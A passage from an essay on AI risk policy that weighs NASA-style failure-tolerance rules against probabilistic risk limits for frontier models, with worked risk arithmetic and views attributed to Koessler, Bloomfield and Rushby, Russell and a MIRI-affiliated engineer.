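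A rule that ignores likelihood may also be too strict where other obstacles already prevent the harm, as Koessler and colleagues point out. It may be too lenient where many small dangers add up. Suppose a model has 200 dangerous uses, each behind two safeguards that fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The model satisfies the rule because no single safeguard failure causes harm. But if someone attempts each use once a year, an attempt will succeed about once every 50 years.

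### The case for combining them

Bloomfield and Rushby favor a version of the combination in which developers state an acceptable failure rate, build in more than one layer of protection, and argue for both in a safety case. Koessler and colleagues propose another version, which uses risk limits when setting capability thresholds. Russell may also support a version. A third-party summary of a talk, *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, reports that he wants regulators to check models against "behavioral red lines" before release, with a different tolerance for each kind of harm.

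The need for both a failure-tolerance rule and a probability estimate is clearest when the limit on risk is very strict. Suppose a company calculates that its model has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation omits something important and the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible omission, so refining the rest of the calculation would barely help. A second safeguard that works differently might help, because it can stop some dangers that the company overlooked. The estimate is still useful for finding small risks that add up and for deciding which safeguards to improve first.

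Combining a fixed rule with a risk estimate can also weaken the rule. At NASA, a low calculated risk can help a program get an exemption from failure tolerance. If an AI company used an optimistic estimate to set its capability thresholds, it would set them too high, and its fixed rule would contain the same error as the estimate. A single misunderstanding can also affect both requirements, as probably happened with Starliner. A regulator could keep them partly independent by requiring a minimum number of safeguards regardless of the estimated risk.

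The engineer writing for MIRI objects on more basic grounds that mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can show the required level of safety. On this view, adding up several weak assurances would not justify building superintelligence, and the best course is an international agreement not to build it until people know how to do so safely. The engineer guesses that a ban would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10.

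NASA's practice does not show whether that policy is right, because NASA assumes that some missions are worth a substantial risk to volunteers. But in principle, a vehicle that fails either of NASA's two requirements does not fly until the program fixes it or a named official accepts the exception. An AI developer that adopted the combination would have to accept the same consequence, even for a model it had already spent a great deal of money to train.
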